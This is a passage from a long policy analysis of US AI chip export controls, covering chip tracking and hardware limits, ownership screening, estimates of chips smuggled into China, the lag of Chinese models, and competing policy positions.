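Foreign buyers can reasonably worry that a later rule could allow chips to be shut off remotely. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Foster's original plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable a chip or slow its links if its location couldn't be verified. The Chip Security Act as introduced required only location checks at first, and measuring a delay doesn't let anyone turn a chip off. But PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* notes that the bill also directed the Commerce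 Department to study further mechanisms, which it could then require.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and mentioned American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, or hidden ways to gain access. Losing Chinese customers over tracking would not matter for chips that are banned from sale to China, but it could matter for licensed H200s. A buyer in Indonesia or Brazil might also prefer an untracked Chinese chip. Supporters of the bill answer that reliable tracking would let Washington relax other restrictions, and the August 2025 text includes larger shipments to more partners among its aims. A Malaysian company now waiting for a licence would benefit from accepting tracking in return for easier access to chips, but the extract of the bill that states this aim doesn't guarantee the shipments.

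### Finding out who owns the buyer

Exporters usually ask for a customer's name, address and business details. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that they also ask for the customer's full chain of ownership, its directors and major shareholders, and the address where the chips will run. The exporter would check these names against the Entity List and other American blacklists, using commercial software that searches company filings around the world.

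Suppose a new company in Kuala Lumpur that isn't on any list of restricted buyers orders 500 B200s. The company register shows that a Hong Kong firm owns it, and the Hong Kong register shows that the firm's parent is in Shenzhen. Having a Chinese parent is enough to require a licence, but an exporter that checks only the buyer's name will miss it. To find it, the exporter has to trace the ownership to the top, much as reporters did with New Matrix.

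The method fails if the Shenzhen company pays a Malaysian citizen to hold the shares in their own name, or if the register is closed or out of date. A company can also change owners after the sale, when the exporter is no longer checking. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS eventually set minimum standards for the software, since a poor database could give exporters false confidence.

Ownership screening is useful only if sellers do it. In the proposed audits, exporters would upload a report on every customer that bought more than a set number of chips. BIS's software would compare the reports with licences and shipping records, and flag any large buyer with no report. To hide a customer, an exporter would have to leave out the report and also keep the sale out of the shipping records.

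### Measuring how much computing a customer uses

The simplest check is whether a customer's use of chips fits its business. A small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips should have a good explanation. But a smuggler can set up or buy a company that would plausibly need that many, so Avellar and Grunewald give the check a low rating.

An audit of cloud provision relies on numbers. The provider gathers billing records and logs for each large customer and calculates:

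total operations = peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

Take the company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators to stay below the November 2026 threshold. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 35 per cent of that speed, roughly what DeepSeek's figures imply for V3, one operator would supply in 90 days:

(989 × 10¹²) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10⁶) × 700 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations

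That is a little more than half the computation DeepSeek used to train V3. Together, the ten operators would supply nearly six times what V3 needed, but no single report would show it. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think cloud providers would need to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Providers may not want to tell competitors who their customers are, so they could report to BIS instead.

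The audit has other weaknesses. A dishonest provider can falsify its logs, although an auditor can compare them with bills and electricity use. Reports would arrive only twice a year, so a training run could start and finish between reports. DeepSeek-V3's main run took less than two months.

The total also doesn't show what the customer was computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work, and it wouldn't distinguish an exempt recommendation system from a language model.

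### Hardware that limits what a chip can do

The ten checks produce evidence, and a person then decides how to respond. Researchers are also working on chips that would enforce limits automatically. A false alarm from a delay-based check might send an inspector on a needless trip, but a mistake by an automatic lock could shut down a data centre.

One proposal would give each chip an allowance of operations and require the owner to get a new licence once the chip has used it up. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip, each containing fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together the blocks would take up about half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and they are not secure against an owner who tries to change the count.

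Another proposal would limit a chip's connections. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow link to the outside. Such a group could answer users' questions, because sending text requires little data, but it would be of little use in a large training run, where groups must constantly exchange large updates. They think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to make sure nobody added a faster cable.

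Most of the proposed hardware is much further from being ready. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work had started in 2026, such chips would become common between about 2031 and 2034, and unrestricted older chips would still be in use. Ansari also argues that no design will keep out a determined government, so engineers should aim to make tampering visible.

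Rival governments would have to trust the hardware too. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point to suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. China could fear that an American security chip had been weakened in a similar way. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the hardware together, or that each side could make its own security processor and the AI chip would run only if both processors authorized it. Neither government could then secretly unlock the chip alone, but either could stop it from working.

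## How much leaks, and whether leaky controls still work

Nobody can count the restricted chips in China until location checks are widely used, so researchers estimate the number from the smuggling that prosecutors, journalists and customs offices have noticed. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

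Epoch AI combined two estimates to get its figure for chips smuggled into China. One starts from chips that disappeared from legitimate trade outside China, and the other from chips on sale inside it. A smuggler has to divert a chip and then pass it to a user, so the two methods should give roughly the same number.

### From alleged diversions to a total

For the first estimate, Epoch AI used court documents and press reports to list 12 cases of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025. The smallest involves a college student with six A100s. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 of those H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together almost nine-tenths of the total. The Megaspeed entry covers the difference between the 136,000 or more chips the company imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found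 at Megaspeed's sites.

Epoch AI then had to guess how much diversion nobody has found. Its central assumption is that a quarter has come to light, partly because investigators detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It thinks these are better comparisons than drug smuggling, since catching a regular chip smuggler can expose all the earlier shipments too. The naive calculation is:

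282,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.13 million

That is about twice the median Epoch AI got from this method, 530,000. The main reason is that Epoch AI doesn't take the allegations at full value. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also takes about a fifth off for inaccurate reporting. Using the midpoint of each range, and leaving the smaller cases as they are:

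(0.75 × 141,000) + (0.5 × 111,000) + 30,000 ≈ 191,000

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000

Epoch AI repeatedly sampled values at random from the full ranges instead of using midpoints, which probably explains the rest of the difference. The table shows both calculations for other detection rates.

| Share of diversion detected | Allegations at full value | After the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
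| 25% | 1,130,000 | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

The estimate varies by a factor of eight depending on one number, which has very little direct evidence behind it. Epoch AI gives the top of its range as 80 per cent in the main text but 60 per cent in a note.

The two big cases may also overlap. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the unnamed buyer in the Super Micro case as different companies with different suppliers. In December 2026 prosecutors alleged that defendants in that case had also helped divert servers for Megaspeed, so some chips might appear on the list twice.

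### Counting the sellers in China

It isn't illegal to sell these chips inside China, so dealers advertise them. In July 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* identified more than 70 such distributors, and a month later *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. One dealer described a single order of 2,000 chips. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips were sold between April and July 2025, while the H20 was banned.

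Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The ranges are so wide that the sensible midpoint is the geometric one, about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find:

75 × 1,600 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

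Its published figure for 2024, which blends both methods, is 169,000 chips.

For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the diversion estimate is 530,000. Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion estimate, but its combined estimate of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure. Both estimates have a long tail of very high values, and the combined estimate averages a random draw from each, so an occasional huge value from either raises the result.

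Averaging the two methods' estimates also narrows the range, which is justified only if their errors are independent. The methods share some evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's list of resale evidence, and some of the servers on sale in mid-2025 may have been the ones in the Super Micro indictment.

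### Other estimates, and a gap in Malaysian trade data

Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS simulated two routes, one through shell companies that buy small numbers of chips from resellers, and the other through cloud companies that buy in bulk and send some of their chips on to China. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, though the true number could have been between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

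ChinaTalk added its own estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024, for a total of 452,000. Its model had given 240,000 for 2025 before the Super Micro indictment. The indictment raised that estimate by 30 per cent, although the smuggling it described had already happened.

The estimates agree more closely on the number of chips than on their total computing power. Epoch AI's total of 466,000 chips is 23 per cent above the combined CNAS and ChinaTalk figure, but 47 per cent above it in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are much faster than H100s. The agreement on chip numbers is only mildly reassuring, because all three estimates rely on the CNAS model or its results.

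Customs records offer a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce this kind of gap, because someone sending restricted servers out of Malaysia has a reason to mislabel them, but much less reason to do so when they arrive in China, where selling them is legal. At $30,000 to $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would correspond to 80,000 to 107,000 chips.

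However, trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, describes persistent discrepancies between American and Chinese figures for trade between the two countries, partly because American records leave out some imports. Goods shipped through a third place such as Hong Kong can also appear under different partners in each country's statistics. In addition, many servers contain no AI chips. Still, a gap this large on a single route makes the low end of the CNAS range hard to believe.

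The Malaysian gap also shows how little a search for named chips can find. The 50 shipments that C4ADS (2026) traced were worth less than half a per cent of it.

### Where China's computing power comes from

Smuggling is one of four sources. ChinaTalk estimated all of them, for a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026.

| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main unknown |
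|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | How many A100s China bought before October 2022 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | How much smuggling nobody has detected |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | How well they work in practice |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Whom foreign data centres serve |

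A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million before the two compared notes. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. If it refers to 8-bit operations, it equals half as many.

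On Epoch AI's higher estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power inside China, or a little over a fifth counting rented chips. At the top of the range, China would have smuggled in more than it made or lawfully imported. But even the median estimate of 660,000 is only about 3 per cent of the world's total, roughly what one American laboratory, xAI, had at the time.

China has gained much more computing power through legal gaps in the controls than through smuggling. About 400,000 of the 460,000 H100-equivalents it imported lawfully came from chips that Nvidia and AMD had adapted to the American limits, such as the H800 and H20. Adding rented chips brings the lawful total to about 1.4 million, two to three times the estimates for smuggling, and perfect enforcement of the old rules would not have reduced it.

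The domestic figure also includes chips made with leaked dies. Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the total. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of its 910B chips, which use one die each, and 650,000 of its 910Cs, which use two. TSMC is thought to have made 2.9 million dies for Huawei through Sophgo, more than the 1.9 million these chips need. But Huawei also had dies from SMIC, so nobody outside the company can say how many of its "domestic" chips contain dies made in Taiwan.

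H100-equivalents measure only how fast a chip calculates, so they undervalue the H20. ChinaTalk counts almost 1.5 million H20s as 224,000 H100s. Measured by memory speed, which matters more for answering users' questions, those H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s.

The table leaves out the H200s that Washington approved in 2026. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of them were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to import them. That would nearly match Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling through 2025. But at $25,000 each they would have cost $15 billion, and Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in its latest quarter. No one has yet explained the discrepancy.

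### A shrinking share

A stock of smuggled chips loses importance quickly because the rest of the world keeps buying. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. That is three times the median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China through 2025.

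Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

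Smugglers would need millions of chips to close a gap of that size, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* judges this unlikely. But a few hundred thousand chips can matter a great deal if they go to the right laboratory, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048.

### How much the controls have denied

To judge what the controls do despite the leaks, one has to compare China's computing power with what it would have had without them. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China had historically provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Suppose that Chinese buyers would have kept taking a fifth of the world's AI chips, which totalled about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025:

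20 million × 0.2 = 4 million

ChinaTalk estimates that there are 1.8 million chips inside China, or 2.8 million including rented ones. If China would otherwise have kept up with American spending, the controls have cut its computing power by 55 per cent, or 29 per cent counting rented chips, even after leaks. This may overstate the loss, because Chinese companies might have lacked the money to keep up, or Beijing might have steered them to Huawei anyway. It could also understate the loss, because without controls China would have bought H100s instead of H20s.

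The controls also make chips more expensive. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, a dealer charged $103 million for servers that would normally cost about $50 million. At these markups, a laboratory with a fixed budget gets half to two-thirds as many chips.

The shortage has not always been obvious. According to a September 2024 *Financial Times* headline cited by CNAS, Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, even though Washington was trying to limit China's supply. Chinese buyers still had the A100s and H800s they had bought lawfully, and demand was lower than in 2026.

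### How far Chinese models trail

The controls are meant to limit what Chinese AI can do by restricting its access to computing power. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released in April 2026, and found that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

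chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

It then converts ability to a scale on which every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance. The eight months come from comparing V4 with older American models. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

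DeepSeek's own tests put V4 level with models only about two months old. The percentages CAISI measured suggest that its result differs from DeepSeek's mostly because the two chose different tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (SMT 2025) | 99 | 96 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 96 | 90 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 74 |
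| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, unpublished set) | 79 | 46 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 78 | 44 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 32 |

The first two tests are almost too easy to separate good models, since scores are capped at 100. Developers can also prepare for a published test, deliberately or not, by training on similar questions, which is harder to do for a test they have never seen. CAISI's results call for some caution because it belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to make sure it was running the model properly.

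The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presents the result as Chinese models losing ground. CAISI makes the more modest claim that the American lead tends to be about eight months. A steady eight-month lag can still mean a growing gap in ability if the leaders speed up, because they then make more progress each month.

The measurement also predates Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.4, which came out later in 2026. China's position doesn't depend on DeepSeek alone. CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, but took the release as a sign that more Chinese companies were joining the country's leading AI developers.

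### What Chinese developers say about chips, and how DeepSeek trained V4

Chinese developers have blamed limited access to chips for some of the lag. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2, a model from late 2025, attributes the model's narrower world knowledge, compared with leading closed models, to its having been trained with less computing power. DeepSeek had little to gain from such a specific admission. Moonshot has also forecast slower releases without its overseas computing.

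V4 complicates both sides' arguments. If Unemployment Labs is right that DeepSeek trained it on Blackwell chips, the company either rented them abroad or used smuggled ones. In either case, the controls did not stop a leading Chinese laboratory from training its main model on restricted chips. But DeepSeek's use of American chips years after the controls began would also suggest that Huawei's were not an adequate substitute. Similarly, CNAS had earlier found that only two of 22 notable models trained entirely in China by 2025 used Chinese chips.

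Efficiency has made up for some of the shortage. CAISI compared the price of solving the same tasks with V4 and with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, with prices ranging from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above. Prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency, since a company can sell below cost to win customers. Z.AI claims a larger efficiency gain from the new design of GLM-5.4.

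Efficient methods don't cancel an advantage in chips. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so an American laboratory can adopt them and run them on far more hardware. Such methods help a Chinese laboratory catch up only if its rivals don't use them, or if extra computing power stops making much difference.

### Why the gap does not show what the controls caused

An eight-month gap doesn't by itself show how well the controls work, because the gap without them is unknown. Chinese models might have drawn level, in which case the controls account for all eight months. American companies might have led by eight months anyway, in which case the controls achieved nothing. Or the gap might have been a year, and the shortage pushed Chinese engineers into improvements that shortened it. Measuring the current gap more precisely would not settle which is right.

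Other factors affect the gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they might have bought fewer chips even in a free market. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20 and held up the H200. Distillation narrows the gap by letting Chinese developers benefit from American computing without having the chips.

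A rough calculation suggests that these other factors are large. The American share of the world's AI computing power is about seven times the Chinese share. The world's total grows 3.3-fold a year, so it takes about 20 months to grow sevenfold. If a country's models depended only on its stock of chips, one might expect Chinese models to trail by about 20 months, but CAISI measured a gap of eight. Distillation, rented chips, published research and good engineering could all account for the difference, as could the fact that a laboratory needs only enough chips for its own training runs, whatever the national total. A small gap in models is therefore compatible with the controls having a large effect on China's supply of chips.

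### Evidence that could settle more of it

If chips are the bottleneck, Chinese models should lag most in abilities that take the most computing to develop, such as those that depend on very large training runs or reinforcement learning on long tasks. The hacking and programming results in the CAISI table fit this pattern a bit. They would also fit if DeepSeek had prepared mainly for published tests. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need unpublished tests of both the abilities that take the most computing and those that take less.

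Prices could show how scarce chips are. A regular series of rental prices for the same Nvidia chip in Shanghai, Johor and California would show when the controls began to hurt and how much each rule change mattered, which a single headline from 2024 can't do. The laboratories' records would be better still, particularly of experiments they cancelled or models they delayed for lack of free chips. Moonshot's forecast is the closest public equivalent, but it is a prediction from a company that wants to keep its access.

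Sudden rule changes can also help test whether the controls work, if they change how many chips arrive. The January 2026 decision to allow H200 sales could have been a good test, but Beijing held the chips back and Nvidia later stopped shipping them. The 2025 H20 ban was also a weak test, because it lasted only about four months and smugglers were active throughout.

The next opportunity comes on 17 February 2027, when data centres that already rent large numbers of restricted chips to Chinese companies will need licences to continue. If BIS refuses most of them, Chinese developers could lose about a third of their computing power around then. Researchers could then compare companies that depend heavily on overseas chips with those that have more at home, and see whose next models are late. But the companies have known the date since November, so some may have brought their training runs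 forward.

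## The dispute over restricting AI abroad

The evidence on chips and models is compatible with opposite policies. The argument over which to choose took shape within days of R1's release in January 2025, when several analysts drew very different conclusions about the controls from DeepSeek's own training figures.

### What people concluded from DeepSeek

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that V3 was in line with existing trends. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold a year. V3 appeared roughly a year after the American models people compared it with, and he judged it worse than them by about a factor of two in effective computing:

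4 × 2 = 8

On that trend, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train, without any special breakthrough. Companies put such savings into training better models, so Amodei expected chips to matter as much as before. He thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips. In his view, only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting that many.

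Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim made a similar case in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). Over 12 years, better algorithms had halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months, or 18 times in all. That cut the computing needed by a factor of about 262,000, which makes V3 look much less surprising. They blamed DeepSeek's success on gaps in the controls, including the year in which Nvidia could sell the H800. They wanted Washington to restrict the H20 and give BIS more technical staff.

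The Foundation for American Innovation argued in *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) that the controls had hardly begun to work, because new chips take two or three years to develop and deliver, and the ones China had bought lawfully were still fairly new. It wanted to close the H20 and remote-access gaps. It compared DeepSeek's methods to a way of making a car go ten times farther on the same petrol, which would make oil reserves more valuable.

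Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Chinese engineers who couldn't get more chips had to make more efficient use of those they had, while their American rivals felt less pressure to economise. Once China could make leading chips, it would have both the hardware and the efficient methods. The commentary recommended outpacing China through domestic investment and regulation that favours innovation.

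Lin and Heim replied that a chip shortage also limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, and that if scarcity produced better research, start-ups with little computing power would lead the field. This is a good answer to the claim that scarcity helps overall, but scarcity can still push engineers towards particular inventions. It probably did at DeepSeek, which put a lot of work into overcoming the H800's slow links.

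Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, thought the debate focused too much on a single model. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, Ball (2025) argued that the controls were never likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a particular score, especially when it could distil a stronger model. He thought they made more sense as a way to deny China "an AI computing ecosystem" with enough chips to run good models for millions or billions of people, because the economic and military benefits would come from such wide use.

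### How the predictions fared

Amodei and the Foundation for American Innovation expected the American lead in chips to grow as Nvidia's Blackwell generation spread, and by 2026 the lead was very large. Rhodium Group reported in early 2025 that BIS officials expected the growing lead to make Chinese developers less competitive.

That hasn't clearly happened. Amodei put V3 close to American models seven to ten months older, and CAISI found V4 about eight months behind in 2026. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a competitor's judgement and the second comes from a set of tests. BIS's forecast assumed that Chinese laboratories would be limited to older hardware, but DeepSeek apparently trained V4 on Blackwells. The forecast may have failed because the controls leaked, in which case its failure is little evidence of what a working ban would do.

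Amodei was probably too optimistic about smuggling. He wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but that it is hard to hide even $10 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate is 466,000 smuggled chips by the end of 2025. At $30,000 to $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server:

466,000 × $30,000 ≈ $14 billion

466,000 × $40,000 ≈ $19 billion

At the low end of Epoch AI's range, the total would be only about $6 billion to $8 billion. Amodei also doubted that anyone could smuggle a million chips, and Epoch AI's central estimate is still less than half that number.

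Amodei's larger forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge. China already has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented ones, but many companies share them. His phrase "millions of chips" seems to refer to the number a single developer would need.

In January 2025, Brookings named smuggling and remote access as weaknesses in the controls, and both proved large. Its main claim, that the controls speed up China's progress, is much harder to test because nobody knows what Chinese engineers would have done with more chips. Brookings also expects China to make leading chips but gives no date, and Huawei had not caught up by 2026.

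Ball's account has held up best so far. Individual Chinese companies kept producing strong models, while heavy user demand left the country so short of chips that Beijing planned to let some firms buy H200s.

### Tighten and enforce

The policy dispute has since grown to four main positions. Chris McGuire, who served on President Biden's National Security Council, wants stricter rules and better enforcement, as do Amodei, RAND's Lin and Heim, and two members of Congress, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren.

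Supporters of the controls argue mainly that advanced AI needs more computing power than China can yet supply for itself. Amodei adds that even a temporary lead could last, because AI can help build better AI. He fears that if the United States and China had equally good models, China could direct more talent and money to military uses. If they are right, leaks are a reason to repair the controls, since each chip kept out of China still limits its computing power.

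Megaspeed shows why supporters don't want to leave the checks to sellers. Drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*, McGuire writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new Singapore company three weeks after Washington tightened its controls on Chinese-owned buyers in 2023. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers or experience in the business, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Sellers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singapore company.

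Even after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list in June 2025, other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying it. McGuire suspects that Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, may have been one of them. Export controls don't stop anyone from selling chips to a Chinese company inside the United States, which McGuire considers another gap. He wants investigators to find out how many chips went to which data centres.

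The main difficulty with closing gaps in the controls is that each new restriction interferes more with other countries' business. Requiring licences for chip exports to Malaysia, for example, also burdens Malaysian companies that don't divert any chips. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) warns that extending the controls to third countries would isolate American suppliers and achieve little else. That risk is limited while China has few AI chips to export, but it will grow if Chinese production grows. Supporters of tighter controls therefore have to show that the American lead, currently measured in months, is worth these drawbacks, which may increase.

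### Sell widely

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues in written testimony for the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). His premise is that a country whose engineers write their software for Nvidia chips can't easily switch to Huawei's, so American companies keep the revenue and the US government retains some influence over the buyer.

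In 2019 American officials feared that the world's 5G phone networks would come to depend on Huawei's good, cheap equipment, giving Beijing leverage over the countries that used it. By the same reasoning, Washington would gain leverage if the world ran its AI on Nvidia chips. Rhodium Group found that the hope of such leverage was behind the AI Diffusion Rule, which aimed to tie other countries to American suppliers before China could offer an alternative. So supporters and opponents of the restrictions both want to sell to countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, and disagree mostly about the conditions.

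They disagree much more about selling to China itself. Brookings describes President Trump's H200 decision as an attempt to make Chinese companies dependent on chips a step below Nvidia's best, so that they wouldn't bother to develop their own. But dependence gives Washington power only if it might cut off the supply, and Beijing knows that. After Washington banned the H20 and then allowed it again, Chinese officials had little reason to count on the H200.

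China has also accepted worse domestic products before. Brookings notes that China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payments market while its own network, UnionPay, was still much worse. Mastercard did not process a domestic transaction there until 2024. If Beijing treats chips the same way, sales to China would add to its computing power for a few years without creating the lasting dependence that is supposed to justify them.

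### Control chips and leave models open

Ball and the Foundation for American Innovation support the chip controls but oppose restrictions on open models. They argue that advanced chips are scarce and come from a few factories, whereas ideas spread. Ball wrote that discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". DeepSeek worked out its own version of OpenAI's reasoning method within months, and no licensing rule could have prevented that.

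They also see American open models as a source of influence. The Foundation for American Innovation expects governments to prefer models that they can run and inspect themselves, and warns that a Chinese model could contain hidden malicious behaviour. It wants American developers to lead in open models and a government institute to audit them. The proposed ENFORCE Act would have made this harder by letting the Commerce Department ban the release of the most advanced open models. According to Ball, it nearly became part of the defence bill in 2024.

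Ball accepted in January 2025 that open models might one day be too dangerous to release, but argued that the benefits outweighed the risks until models could carry out large autonomous cyberattacks, which he thought even o1 and R1 could not do. The best objection is that by then a developer may already have published the weights, and nobody can recall them. The question has become more pressing. The Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank that published McGuire's comments, notes that on 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk.

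The Foundation for American Innovation proposes "proactive defense", which means preparing for dangerous abilities to spread instead of relying on safeguards before a model's release. This works better against some threats than others. A company with a good model of its own can patch its software faster, but there may be no equivalent fix for a new pathogen.

### Rely on adoption instead of denial

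A 2026 Brookings commentary argues that the United States should worry less about holding China back and more about how widely each country uses AI. Its premise is that most businesses need a model that is cheap, reliable and built into their work rather than the very best one, so a lag of a few months makes little practical difference.

China has advantages in putting AI to wide use. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. By some estimates, Chinese models cost on average a sixth as much per token as American ones. The Chinese government's AI Plus policy encourages companies to use AI in science, industry and consumer services. An export ban would not reduce these advantages, whereas building power stations and making models cheaper in the United States would.

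The position has three weaknesses. A few months may matter a great deal in cyberattack and defence, where the side with the better model could find a flaw first. Running a model for hundreds of millions of people also takes a lot of chips, as Ball pointed out, so if wide adoption is the goal, denying China chips still slows China down. And the United States can build power stations while restricting exports.

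Brookings argued less convincingly that Chinese companies no longer needed American chips. It cited DeepSeek's V4, which can run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but DeepSeek apparently trained it on Blackwells. It also called the reported scale of remote access marginal, whereas by ChinaTalk's estimate, rented chips are the largest single source of China's computing power. Brookings's claim that American companies had no share left in the Chinese market became outdated within months, when licensed H200s began to arrive.

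### Slowing AI, and reaching agreements with China

Some arguments about the controls concern AI that would be dangerous no matter who built it. If governments wanted to slow its development, they would need a way to influence the people building it, and restricting chips is the most obvious one. A few companies under American and allied law make nearly all the best chips. Scher and Thiergart's proposals for verifying an international agreement depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are, which is much easier if the exporting country has kept track of them.

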